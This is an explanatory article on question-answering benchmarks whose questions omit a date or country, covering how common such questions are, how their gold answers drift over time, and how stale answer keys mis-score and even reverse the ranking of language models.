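# Benchmark questions that leave out the date or the country: why they cannot be scored reliably, how they are found and how they are fixed

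## What makes a question depend on an unstated date or place

Researchers often measure what a language model knows with a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with an answer key. A program or a second model counts how many of the model's replies agree with the answers in the key, which are called gold answers. Many benchmarks are static, meaning that their builders publish the questions and gold answers once and do not update them. This does no harm to a question about the chemical symbol for gold, but other questions have a correct answer only relative to a time or a place. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, estimated that such questions make up roughly one in six of those in NQ-Open, a widely used set of questions that people had typed into Google.

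TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions from 2017, includes a question about the current Attorney General for England and Wales, with Dominic Grieve as the gold answer. By the time Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) checked it for *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Richard Hermer held the post. Each answer is correct for the years that person was in office. Questions about the latest champion of a sport also depend on the date. France held the men's football World Cup in 2019, and Argentina held it in 2023. Questions about legal age limits need both a country and a date. The minimum voting age is 18 in India and 16 in Austria, and in most American states it was 21 until 1971.

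A question is unanchored if its answer depends on a date or place that is missing from both its text and the accompanying data. The date or place that settles the answer, such as 2019 or Austria, is the context value. Pletenev and colleagues distinguish evergreen questions, whose answers stay the same, from mutable questions, whose answers change over time. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) defines four types of regional knowledge, one of which is region-conditional, meaning that a question can have different correct answers in different regions. Its examples include voting ages and speed limits.

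### The answer as a function of question, time and place

The correct answer to a question can be written as a function, *a* = *f*(*q*, *t*, *p*), where *q* is the wording of the question, *t* the date and *p* the place. A benchmark builder writes a gold answer for one date and one place, *a*₀ = *f*(*q*, *t*₀, *p*₀), but the static benchmark usually stores only the pair (*q*, *a*₀), without the date or place. Someone who runs the benchmark later, at *t*₁, may get a reply that is correct for that date, *f*(*q*, *t*₁, *p*₀), but differs from *a*₀. This growing gap between stored answers and the facts is called answer drift. Drift takes time to build up, but a difference of place affects scoring from the day of release, because the correct answer for another country never matched *a*₀.

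Benchmark builders can keep a question's gold answer from changing in two ways. The first is pinning, which fixes the date or place in the question itself. For example, the holder of the men's World Cup at the end of 2019 will always be France. The second is to use a snapshot, a frozen copy of a source such as Wikipedia or a statute book from a known date, and treat whatever answer it contains as correct.

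Zhang and Choi define dependence formally. A context *c* has a type and a value. The type is either temporal, with a date or year as its value, or geographical, with a country, city or other political unit as its value. The answer to a question *q* in context *c*ᵢ is *a*ᵢ. A question is context-dependent for a given type if at least two values of that type give different answers, *a*ᵢ ≠ *a*ⱼ. The question about the voting age is geographically dependent because its answer differs between Austria and India, no matter how many other countries share the limit of 18.

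The two researchers consider time and place separately, which they acknowledge is a simplification, but some questions depend on both. For example, TriviaQA gives Princess Beatrice as the gold answer to a question about who is fifth in line to the throne. Pletenev and colleagues note that by 2025 the answer was Prince Harry. Either answer also depends on the throne being the British one. The definition also sets no limit on how far apart the two dates can be. If they can be a few centuries apart, almost every question about a border, an office or an institution is context-dependent.

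### Open signals and hidden dependence

Words such as "current", "last", "next" and "our" refer to different things depending on when or where they are used. Linguists call this deixis, and *TRAVELER* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about time, gives "today" and "yesterday" as examples. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) includes a Google query about when "the new family guy season" comes out. The answer was 27 September 2015 for season 14 of the television series, 25 September 2016 for season 15 and 1 October 2017 for season 16. SituatedQA gives a geographical example, a question about the first COVID-19 vaccine that "our government" authorized. The answer is AstraZeneca's in South Korea and Pfizer's in Australia.

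A list of signal words would catch all of these but miss "How many seasons are there for American Horror Story?", for which Zhang and Choi record the answer 9 on 13 September 2017 and 10 on 18 September 2019. (The ninth season only began to air on the second of those dates, so the counts apparently include seasons that the network had ordered but not yet shown. The question doesn't specify whether to count them.) The answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" also changes, although the past tense makes it read like a question about finished history. The dataset has Reggie Miller for 2005 and Ray Allen for 2014, and Stephen Curry has held the career record since December 2021. Some questions signal only one kind of dependence. In "When was the last time states were created?" the word "last" shows that the answer depends on time, but nothing in the sentence shows that it also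 depends on the country. The answer is 1996 for Nigeria and 1959 for the United States.

Much of the hidden dependence on a date comes from questions about records, running totals and living people, and grammar is a poor guide to it. *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "Who was a Governor of India?", which has many answers over the years, with a question about the first woman in that office, which has one, although both are in the past tense. The first person to do something remains the first, but a record can be broken. Superlatives also differ in whether their answers can change. Pletenev and colleagues treat the biggest star in the sky as mutable, since astronomers keep finding larger ones, and the oldest currency as evergreen. They also point out that the answers to questions about a person stop changing once the person has died,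 so an annotator has to know whether Stephen King is still alive before deciding whether the number of his works is a stable fact.

### Faults that look similar

A simple check separates unanchored questions from several neighbours: supply a date and a place, and see whether exactly one answer remains.

A question with a false premise has no correct answer for any date or place. Zhang and Choi exclude such questions, for example who ran Google before it was founded, because the function *f* has no value for them. A sound question can also acquire a false premise as time passes. 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset from 2020, has a question about where Karin Stoltenberg's husband works, with the United Nations as its gold answer. Pletenev and colleagues list the present answer as "He has died". Her husband, the Norwegian politician Thorvald Stoltenberg, died in 2018, before the dataset came out, so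 a benchmark's release date is not a reliable guide to when its answers were true.

A question that contains an ambiguous name can still have several answers after a date is added. Min and colleagues give the example of how many sacks Clay Matthews made in his American football career, which is 69.5 for the father and 91.5 for the son. A question can have both faults. The son's total was still rising while he played, so a question about it then also needed a date. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) uses the wider term "underspecified" for any question whose interpretation requires additional context. This covers a question about "the Giants", who may be a football or a baseball team, as well as "what's the capital?", which needs only the name of a country. Figures for underspecified questions therefore include questions whose fault is not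 a missing date or place.

Specifying the date and place does not settle a disputed fact, because informed people there and then still disagree about it. Some questions, however, are both disputed and dependent on place. Romanou and colleagues count some contested history as region-conditional because national curricula accept different answers to it. The country determines which answer an examiner expects, even though historians may still dispute it.

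Finally, a gap in a model's training data does not make a question depend on an unstated date. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A question about the winner of the 2026 World Cup has one permanent answer, but a model with a 2025 cutoff cannot have learned it. Conversely, a model may be able to name every Attorney General of the past thirty years and still have no way to tell which one the answer key lists when the question omits the date.

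### Has changed, could change, is expected to change

When people say that an answer "changes", they may mean that it has changed, that it could change or that it is expected to change. A benchmark builder's choice among these meanings determines which questions to keep. Zhang and Choi mention the capital of Kazakhstan as a case that requires knowledge of the country's history. The government moved from Almaty in December 1997 to a city then called Akmola, renamed it Astana in 1998 and Nur-Sultan in 2019, and restored the name Astana in 2022. So the answer *has changed* several times. It *could change* again, as any country's capital could. Deciding whether it *is expected to change* requires a forecast, and a forecaster without special knowledge would say no for Kazakhstan and yes for Indonesia, whose government is building a new capital, Nusantara.

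Annotators can check the backward-looking test against the record. SituatedQA relies largely on this test, and its annotators wrote down the current answer, the previous one and the dates when the answer changed. But the test can be wrong in both directions about whether a gold answer will go out of date. A change that happened before the builder wrote the gold answer cannot make it outdated, and a fact that has never changed may change next month. The possibility test is useless as a filter because almost nothing passes it except mathematics, definitions and completed events.

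Expectation, the last of the three, is what a builder needs for a durable answer key, but it is also the hardest to apply consistently. Pletenev and colleagues told their annotators to treat most facts as established if they had stood for 20 to 30 years, with allowance for the subject. Kazakhstan's capital is hard to classify under this rule because the seat of government has been in the same city for 29 years, but the city has had its current name for only four. A strict reading would also have classed the identity of the British monarch as settled in 2021, after 69 years of Elizabeth II. Annotators would presumably have avoided that mistake, but by relying on common sense about political offices instead of the rule. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) is more cautious. Its dataset leaves out 321 questions whose answers change over time and keeps 28 that technically depend on time but should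 stay stable for the foreseeable future, each flagged for a later check. One of the 28 is about the most populous country, and its answer is India, although the correct answer was China until 2023.

### Rates of change

Some answers are expected to change much sooner than others, but a two-way split between evergreen and mutable answers puts a share price in the same class as a head of state. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) replaces this split with twelve classes based on the expected time until the answer first changes: an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, many years, and never. The president of the United States belongs under "a few years" and the chemical symbol for gold under "never". In a static benchmark, the class estimates how long a question's stored answer will stay correct.

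Their second dimension, which they call stationarity, is whether the answer changes at a steady rate. The date of the World Technology Summit changes every year, so a question about it is stationary. The leader of the Olympic medal table changes at short intervals during the Games and then not at all until the next ones, which makes that question non-stationary. A yearly review would keep the Summit's date correct, but no fixed interval suits the medal table, and a benchmark builder who writes that question between two Games could easily mistake it for a stable one.

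Piryani and colleagues built a dataset on this scheme, RecencyQA, with 4,031 questions, and labelled 1,121 of them (28 per cent) as having a rate that depends on circumstances. The distinction between steady and unsteady rates is useful, but the 28 per cent is a rough estimate at best. The team asked one model, Llama 3.3 70B, for the class of each question 13 times and took the most frequent reply. They held that 13 replies, one more than the number of classes, would ensure a strict majority, but that number ensures only that some class comes up at least twice. Three other models then voted on whether the rate was steady, but wherever the 13 replies had disagreed, the team overrode a verdict of "stationary". Disagreement between "a year" and "a few years" thus counts as evidence that the rate varies in the world, when it may only show that the boundary between the two classes is vague. Six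 graduate students checked 240 questions, three students to each. Their majority matched the dataset's rate in 76 per cent of cases, or 81 per cent when answers one class away counted as matches. On steadiness they matched it in 78 per cent, compared with about half expected by chance.

### Whether such questions are unanswerable

Some researchers class questions that lack necessary context as unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain, which means not answering directly and instead, for instance, admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what the question leaves open. It calls for abstention on six kinds of question: those with unknown answers, false premises, stale facts, subjective matters, underspecified context or underspecified intent. It includes the SituatedQA questions that omit a place, labelled as ones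 on which a model should abstain, but leaves out SituatedQA's questions about time. It also uses questions from FreshQA, a benchmark with regularly updated answers, and calls for abstention if the answer changed between the versions of 28 October and 18 December 2024, because the models tested had learned from data older than the change. The problem in those cases is the models' outdated knowledge, which rewording the question would not fix.

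An obvious objection is that people understand such questions in conversation. Someone who asks what the voting age is means the current voting age where they are, and the listener knows this. Zhang and Choi observe that people often see no ambiguity in a context-dependent question, since they assume the present time and location. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025), which deals with queries to data tables, distinguishes queries without a time frame where the user probably wants the most recent figure from queries that have no safe default. On this view, "it depends" is a poor answer to a question whose intended time and place are clear.

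The same work counts "Who has won the most Oscars?" as fully specified, because the question covers all time. Zhang and Choi count a question of the same form, about the record for three-point shots, as dependent on time. The verdicts differ over where "all time" ends. When someone asks the question aloud, it ends that day, but when the question is stored in a file, the end is unspecified.

Huang and colleagues argue that speakers use shared context to narrow down an underspecified question, and that this context is typically missing when researchers run a benchmark. Because a stored question has no asker, its "now" might be the day the builder wrote the gold answer, the model's knowledge cutoff or the day of the test, and these dates move further apart every year. For example, Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, contains a question about which city will host the next Winter Olympics,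 with Beijing as the gold answer. Pletenev and colleagues gave Milan as the correct answer in 2025. The Milan Games took place in February 2026, and the next ones are due in the French Alps in 2030. Each answer was correct at the time, but scoring against the gold answer gives credit only for Beijing.

An unstated place is harder to fill in than an unstated date. According to Zhang and Choi, annotators answering questions about time simply give the current answer and see no problem. When a question lacks a place, they disagree about which one to assume, and such questions often fail to get through annotation. The default that the objection relies on is therefore fairly reliable for time, at least on the day of writing, but weak for place even then. This gives some support to AbstentionBench's decision to require abstention when the place is missing and to leave out SituatedQA's time questions.

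The objection to calling these questions "unanswerable" is right, because a person or a model can answer one by assuming the missing date or place, and can answer it better by stating that assumption. But nobody can tell from the wording alone which date or place the benchmark's builder had in mind. If the answer key has only one answer, a reply counts as correct only if it shares the builder's assumption.

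## How these questions enter benchmarks and how common they are

An answer key is usually tied to a particular date that nobody chose. How this happens is easiest to follow in the Natural Questions benchmark, because Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues describe each step in their paper *Natural Questions* (2019).

### From search query to answer key

The team started with Google queries of at least eight words that several users had entered within a short period. They kept those that looked like questions, such as ones beginning with "who" and a verb, and that had a Wikipedia page in the top five search results. Requiring several users in a short period probably favours topical questions, since many people look up the start of a television season in the same week, but the team did not measure this.

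About 50 annotators then worked through the queries, spending an average of 80 seconds on each. They first judged from the wording alone whether a question was good or bad. Bad questions included those that were ambiguous, rested on false premises or asked for opinions. For a good question, the annotator opened the Wikipedia page, marked the passage that answered it and, where possible, picked out a short answer. A question about India's current environment minister passes easily because it clearly asks for a fact and the page gives a name. A question about the voting age that names no country is more likely to be rejected, because an annotator can see that it needs one.

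A system tested on Natural Questions receives each question with a Wikipedia page, which is a snapshot from a particular time. As Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) explain in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, researchers made NQ-Open by keeping the questions with short answers, of up to five words or word pieces, and discarding the pages. The gold answer to the question about India's environment minister is Harsh Vardhan, who held the post from May 2017 to May 2019. This fits the collection period, 2017 and 2018, so someone who knows Indian politics can work out roughly when the annotator answered, but the question and answer alone do not give the date.

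Other benchmarks lose the context in other ways. The builders of TriviaQA collected questions and answers from online quizzes, so each item is as old as its source quiz. Some builders generate questions automatically by filling sentence templates from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of two benchmarks that pair questions with images, attributes most of their ambiguous questions to this method, because the templates drop qualifying details.

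### Why agreement between annotators misses the date

Benchmark builders often give the same question to several people and treat agreement as a sign that the question is sound. But each person's answer depends on the date and place they assume, so comparing answers can reveal a missing detail only if people assume different ones. People who work on a question in the same month all answer it for that month, so they agree even if the answer will change a month later.

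Annotators do assume different places, and Zhang and Choi give this as the reason few place-dependent questions survive, although they do not count the rejected ones. But if all the annotators live in the United States, they may all give 18 as the voting age, and the question will pass. Recruiting annotators from more countries would expose the missing country, but to find the missing date, a benchmark builder would have to ask the same question again a year or more later.

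Agreement between annotators is also a noisy measure. Min and colleagues report that pairs of annotators gave matching answers to NQ-Open test questions only 49.2 per cent of the time, largely because the questions were ambiguous. Annotators probably agree more often than that on questions about a current officeholder, since the answer is a single name.

The EfficientQA competition organisers built a new test set using the Natural Questions procedure, but had annotators answer the questions later, in early 2019. Existing systems scored slightly lower on the new set, which Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues attribute to the later date. The questions were also new, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time.

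### Making place-dependent questions by deletion

Since few place-dependent questions had survived annotation, Zhang and Choi made their own from NQ-Open questions that named a place. They used one program to find the place name and another to identify its grammatical role. They deleted the name if it modified a noun, and if it followed a preposition, they deleted both. If the name was the subject, they replaced it with "we", which produced questions such as "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" The answer is first for Tokyo and third for Shanghai. They skipped questions with more than one place name and questions that would have had three words or fewer left after the deletion.

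Annotators then marked each shortened question "yes", "maybe" or "no" for dependence on place, and a question counted as dependent if at least two said yes. Other workers checked the original place and answer and added up to two more places with their answers. Only 37 to 46 per cent of the shortened questions, depending on the part of the dataset, depended on place. Deleting a place name often leaves a question that also makes sense for the whole world. Annotators disagreed about "when were electric trains introduced", for example, because it could refer to their first use anywhere or in one country.

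These percentages do not measure how often people leave out a place when they search. The nearest figure Zhang and Choi give for ordinary questions is that 4.4 per cent of NQ-Open questions name a place that affects the answer. They give no figure for questions that need a place but don't name one.

### Five counts of time-dependent questions

There is more evidence about missing dates than missing countries, including five counts that all draw on Natural Questions. For one count, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (*When Benchmarks Age*, 2025) asked a language model three times whether each question's answer could change and used the majority verdict.

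| Count | Questions examined | Who labelled them | Time-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 100 from AmbigQA's development data | Not stated | 13% |
| Zhang and Choi | NQ-Open | Crowdworkers | About 16.5% |
| Pletenev and colleagues | Subset of Natural Questions | Apparently their own classifier | 18% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 7,830 from Natural Questions | Language model | 10.2% |
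| *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* | 2,000 from AmbigQA's data | The researchers | 16% |

AmbigQA's 13 per cent is the hardest figure to compare with the rest. It comes from a sample of 100 questions sorted into six overlapping types of ambiguity. The types' shares add up to 121 per cent, which suggests that all the sampled questions were ambiguous. About half of the development questions are ambiguous, so 13 per cent of those would be only about 7 per cent of all questions. The sample is also so small that the true share among ambiguous questions could be anywhere from about 8 to 21 per cent.

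Zhang and Choi read the 13 per cent as a share of all questions and still consider it an underestimate. Their weaker reason is that a question can depend on time and also have an ambiguity that no date resolves, but AmbigQA's scheme allowed a question to have several types. Their better argument is that people habitually assume the present, so they can overlook a missing date even when they are looking for ambiguity. AmbigQA's workers had instructions to rewrite questions that depended on the time of writing, for up to three of the most recent events before 2018, but they could do this only when they noticed the dependence.

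Zhang and Choi do not show how they calculated the 16.5 per cent, but their other figures suggest that it covers time alone. When the answer was in running text, 11.1 per cent of the annotators' labels marked the question as time-dependent. When it was in a table, such as a list of champions or officeholders, 41.6 per cent did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that tables make up 19 per cent of the answer passages in Natural Questions. Weighting the two rates by these shares gives about 17 per cent, close to the published figure. If that figure does cover only time, questions that leave out the place are additional. Annotators agreed only moderately on the labels, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

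*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* provides an independent check, since its researchers inspected all 2,000 questions by hand. Adding the 28 questions they kept as stable for now brings the share to about 17 per cent. They also tried to balance different classes of question in their sample, which may have shifted the result a little.

Jiang and colleagues' figure is lower partly because they told the model to answer "no" for any question that depended on personal or local context. They also used the full development set, including questions without a short answer, which NQ-Open leaves out. The 18 per cent from Pletenev and colleagues may be slightly high, since their classifier mistakes evergreen questions for mutable ones more often than the reverse. With only about 500 questions, however, the difference from 16.5 per cent could be due to chance. One in six is therefore a reasonable estimate of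 the share of NQ-Open questions whose answers depend on time.

### Other benchmarks

In three other collections of questions, the share in Zhang and Choi's raw labels was 29.9 per cent (WebQuestions), 23.5 per cent (the English part of TyDi QA) and 13.6 per cent (MS MARCO). Another 26.4 per cent of the MS MARCO labels were "maybe", so the share there depends heavily on how one treats doubtful cases. The finished SituatedQA dataset has higher shares, 28 to 36 per cent, but only because the researchers deliberately included many questions with answers in tables.

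Pletenev and colleagues give 17 per cent for MuSiQue, 12 for SQuAD, 10 for HotpotQA, 6 for TriviaQA and 0.1 for 2WikiMultihopQA. The average across these five datasets and Natural Questions is about 10 per cent. The 2WikiMultihopQA figure looks wrong, because they describe using 500 questions from each dataset, and one question out of 500 would be 0.2 per cent. They also list two questions from 2WikiMultihopQA whose answers have changed.

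Jiang and colleagues found rates of 19.6 per cent in TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), 13.8 per cent in BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions) and 11.2 per cent in SelfAware (a test of whether models recognise what they don't know). They found 2.2 per cent in TriviaQA. The two studies report different rates for TriviaQA, but both report a far lower rate there than in Natural Questions.

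The way people wrote the questions may explain some of this. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, distinguish datasets whose questioners already knew the answer from those whose questioners wanted to find it. Quiz writers know the answer and have reason to prefer questions they can reuse, whereas people searching for an answer often want the latest news. But SQuAD's writers also knew the answer, having read it in a Wikipedia passage, and SQuAD's share is twice TriviaQA's. Wikipedia describes leagues and economies in the present tense, and a writer who turns such a sentence into a question can easily keep the tense and leave out the date.

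Studies with wider definitions report much higher percentages. Huang and colleagues classed 15.9 per cent of TriviaQA questions as underspecified, and 53.4 per cent of those in FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. Their classifier flagged one FRAMES question, about the disease that killed a Hungarian composer's father, because historians dispute the cause of death, which no date or country would settle. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* reports missing spatial detail in 27.5 per cent of questions in E-VQA and 30.3 per cent in InfoSeek, both image benchmarks, and missing temporal detail in 10 and 2 per cent respectively. Its examples mostly concern how specific the answer should be, such as whether to give an animal's home as North America or the United States, and adding a date or place to the question would not help there either.

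None of these studies counts time-dependent questions in a general knowledge benchmark released in 2025 or 2026. The older rates may not apply to newer benchmarks, because some benchmark developers have begun to screen for such questions. For example, Pletenev and colleagues note that annotators for SimpleQA, a 2024 benchmark of short factual questions, checked that the answers would not change.

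### How long answers last and why they change

A missing date matters more the sooner the answer changes. Zhang and Choi used their workers' records of current and previous answers to calculate how long each previous answer had been valid. Many had lasted about a year, and some had lasted much longer. Annual events, such as the draft in the American women's basketball league (WNBA), help to explain why a year was common. Workers could leave out a previous answer or a date if they hadn't found it after consulting three articles, so the records may be missing some of the older and slower changes. Even so, a year is short compared with the time it takes to publish a benchmark. When the paper on Natural Questions appeared in July 2019, some of the benchmark's answers were about two years old.

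Pletenev and colleagues compared gold answers from six datasets with the correct answers in 2025 and sorted the changes by how predictable they were.

| Kind of change | Subject of the question | Dataset | Gold answer | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Mayor of the city where Merrill Elam was born | MuSiQue | Lance Bottoms | Andre Dickens |
| Expected | Number of teams in the Greek Super League | SQuAD | 18 | 14 |
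| Expected | Population of the city that contains Yau Ma Tei North | HotpotQA | 7.2 million | 7.4 million |
| Occasional | India's environment minister | Natural Questions | Harsh Vardhan | Bhupender Yadav |
| Occasional | Club that has loaned out the footballer Edoardo Soleri | HotpotQA | A.S. Roma | Spezia |
| Less predictable | Largest economy in Africa | SQuAD | Nigeria | South Africa |

The questions are only loosely grouped, and their answers change for different reasons. A mayor's term has a known end, so a benchmark builder could schedule a review of that answer, but a football league can change its size whenever its organisers decide to. The ranking of African economies can change because a currency loses value.

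They also put the question about the fifth person in line to the throne in the least predictable group. Its gold answer, Princess Beatrice, dropped to sixth when Prince George was born in July 2013. Dominic Grieve, TriviaQA's answer for the "current" Attorney General, left office in July 2014. Both answers were already out of date when TriviaQA was released in 2017.

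## What a fixed answer key does to scores

A grader that compares the reply only with the gold answer cannot tell a wrong reply from one that is correct for a different year or country.

### The expected score on one question

Suppose a model answers an unanchored question *q* as if someone had asked it on date *t* in place *p*, and let *P*(*t*, *p*) be the probability that it assumes that date and place. If the model knows the correct answer for every date and place, its expected score on the question is

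*E* = Σ *P*(*t*, *p*) · 1[*f*(*q*, *t*, *p*) = *a*₀]

where *a*₀ is the gold answer and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. In words, the expected score is the probability that the model's assumed context leads to the same answer as the annotator's. It does not measure knowledge, because this imaginary model knows everything.

A model given the voting-age question might answer for the United States 70 per cent of the time, Austria 20 per cent and India 10 per cent. If the annotator was thinking of India, the gold answer is 18 and the model's expected score is 0.8, because the American answer is also 18. If the annotator was thinking of Austria, the gold answer is 16 and the expected score is 0.2. When the date is missing, the score depends on how long the gold answer stayed correct. France held the men's World Cup from July 2018 to December 2022, so if the gold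 answer is "France", a model gets the point by answering for any date in those four and a half years.

Real models don't know every answer, so each term in the sum also needs a factor for the chance that the model recalls the answer for that context. As a result, a model that never learned of Argentina's victory in 2022 gets the point for answering "France", while a model that did learn of it may lose the point.

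Zhang and Choi gave their questions, with the place names deleted, to a system that looks up Wikipedia passages. When they graded each reply against the answer for one particular place, only 6.1 per cent were correct. When they accepted the answer for any place they had recorded for the question, 22.6 per cent were. Grading against a single place had therefore marked wrong nearly three quarters of the replies that were correct for at least one recorded place.

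### Why more questions do not average the error out

Enlarging a benchmark does not reduce the error from outdated answers in its key. A larger benchmark built by the same method has proportionally more outdated answers, and the same models lose points on them. The error that comes from the chance selection of questions does shrink. For a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is about 1.3 points with 1,000 questions and 0.13 with 100,000. Random mistakes in the key, such as typing errors, lower every model's score by about the same number of points and seldom change the ranking.

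Which models lose points depends partly on their knowledge cutoffs. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested what year models take it to be. One test asked for the year directly, and the other gave the model an opening such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether it continued in the past tense or in the present or future. For models trained to follow instructions, both tests gave a year within one year of the end of the data used in that training. For 13 models without such training, the tense test missed the cutoff by ten months on average. But the year a model takes it to be need not determine which fact it recalls, and an attempt in the same paper to infer the year from models' factual knowledge gave no clear result.

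Models can also give answers that date from well before their cutoff. Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025, and Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, found that at least 20 of 67 models had information about the reform. When asked which province an old address is in, without a date, 14 of the 20 named the new province alone in at most 11 per cent of replies. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised that share to as much as 100 per cent. An address in the old format may itself suggest the old map, so the effect might be weaker for other kinds of question. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that four models also favoured older answers to questions about who holds a position. According to Phan and Nguyen, in only 4.1 to 10.3 per cent of the changes tested did the models favour the previous holder even though the researchers could get them to produce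 the new one. Placing a date before the question recovered the newer answer in 61 to 81 per cent of those cases.

Access to search moves the assumed date in the other direction, towards the day of the test. *Atlas* (2022), a paper on a model that looks up passages before it answers, compares the model's scores on Natural Questions when it uses copies of Wikipedia from different dates. The copy from December 2018, close to when annotators wrote the gold answers, gave the highest score. For a different set of questions, the researchers replaced a 2017 copy with one from 2020. Without further training, the model became about as accurate on the 2020 answers as it had been on the 2017 ones. Users would want these updated answers, but a benchmark with a 2017 key would count each of them as a mistake.

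### A reversed ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the correct answers to 30 of them have changed since its release. Models A and B each answer 776 of the other 970 correctly. On the 30 changed questions, A always gives the new answer and B always gives the old one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 970 unchanged questions | 776 | 776 |
| Correct today on the 30 changed questions | 30 | 0 |
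| True score | 80.6% | 77.6% |
| Matches with the gold answer on the 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Reported score | 77.6% | 80.6% |

A is 3 points better than B, but the benchmark puts B ahead by 3. With 2,000 questions and the same share of changed answers, B would still lead by 3 points. A significance test would not reveal the problem either. If A and B are both right on the same 776 unchanged questions, their scores differ only on the 30 changed ones, and B is marked correct on all 30. Two equally good models would split that unevenly about two times in a billion, so the wrong ranking would be highly statistically significant.

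More generally, if a share *d* of the answers has changed and the two models behave as A and B do, a true lead of *T* for A becomes a reported lead of *T* − 2*d*. If *d* is 3 per cent, any true lead of less than 6 points becomes a deficit. Real models are less consistent. Suppose A gave the new answer to 60 per cent of the changed questions and the old answer to 20 per cent, while B gave the new answer to 30 per cent and the old answer to 50 per cent. A true lead of 0.9 points for A would then become a reported lead of 0.9 points for B, and this shift of 1.8 points is still enough to change the order near the top of many leaderboards.

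Research on answer keys that were wrong from the start suggests a similar effect. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of a benchmark for systems that turn questions into database queries, then re-graded 16 of those systems. On average, 16.4 verdicts per system changed from "wrong" to "right" and 8.0 from "right" to "wrong", and the ranking changed considerably. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which concerns choosing the right dictionary sense of a word, argues that when the best systems are within a point of each other, errors in a few per cent of the answer key can decide their order.

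### Measuring the effect on real benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues made the most direct measurement of outdated answers. On 18 and 19 July 2025, they searched the web for current answers to the questions that a language model had flagged as time-sensitive in five benchmarks. They then put the questions to eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024. A language model judged whether two answers stated the same fact, and human checkers found 97 per cent of its judgments correct.

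For each question there are three answers to compare: the gold answer *y*, the current answer *y*\* and the model's reply *ŷ*. The researchers defined three measures over the *N* time-sensitive questions in a benchmark:

- Dataset Drift Score = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*y* ≠ *y*\*]
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*ŷ* = *y*\* and *ŷ* ≠ *y*]
- Temporal Alignment Gap = (1/*N*) Σ (1[*ŷ* = *y*\*] − 1[*ŷ* = *y*])

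The drift score is the share of gold answers that differ from the current ones, so it depends only on the benchmark. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer but gets no credit. The alignment gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against gold answers, so it is positive when the old key understates the model's accuracy.

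| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions (share of benchmark) | Published drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 251 (2.2%) | 37.05% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 450 (13.8%) | 63.78% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 798 (10.2%) | 24.19% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 160 (19.6%) | 36.88% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 276 (11.2%) | 28.26% | 10.5–22.5% |

A benchmark can have a low misleading rate and still score a model unfairly. A model that gets every answer wrong has a rate of zero, and so does one that gives only outdated answers, although it gets points it doesn't deserve. The share of these undeserved points is the misleading rate minus the alignment gap. For Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the misleading rate is 11.4 per cent and the gap only 0.1, so the old key wrongly failed the model on about 11 per cent of the time-sensitive questions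 and wrongly passed it on another 11 per cent. More than a fifth of the individual verdicts were therefore wrong, but the errors nearly cancelled out and the total was almost exactly right.

The gap was positive in 28 of the 40 model-benchmark pairs, zero in one and negative in 11. The 12 pairs without a positive gap all involve Llama models, as expected if the error depends on the model. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B beats Ministral 8B by 15 points when scored against the gold answers but trails it by 2 points when scored against the current ones. Chance could explain the 2-point deficit, but not the loss of a 15-point lead.

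Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LiveSearch*, give an extreme example of how fast an answer key can go out of date. They took 109 finance questions whose answers update daily, such as a share's latest closing price, and tested whether the previous day's gold answers would still pass. On one day 66 failed, and on the next 68 did. They also compared models' results two days apart, using fresh gold answers each time. One model got 57 of 85 questions right on both dates, but 11 of its correct answers had become wrong and 11 wrong ones had become correct, so a stable total is weak evidence that the results on individual questions are stable. Some of those changes came on questions with the same gold answer on both dates, so they reflect variation in the model's searches as well as changes in the facts.

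### How far to trust the drift scores

The highest drift score in the study, 63.78 per cent for BoolQ, is almost certainly a mistake. BoolQ contains only yes-or-no questions, so the score implies that nearly two thirds of the time-sensitive answers had flipped in about six years. Even random answers would disagree with the gold answers only about half the time. The score is also inconsistent with the study's other figures. GPT-4o mini matched the current answer on 77.8 per cent of these questions and the gold answer on 73.3 per cent, so it must have matched both on at least 51 per cent. The gold and current answers are the same on those questions, so at most 49 per cent could have drifted.

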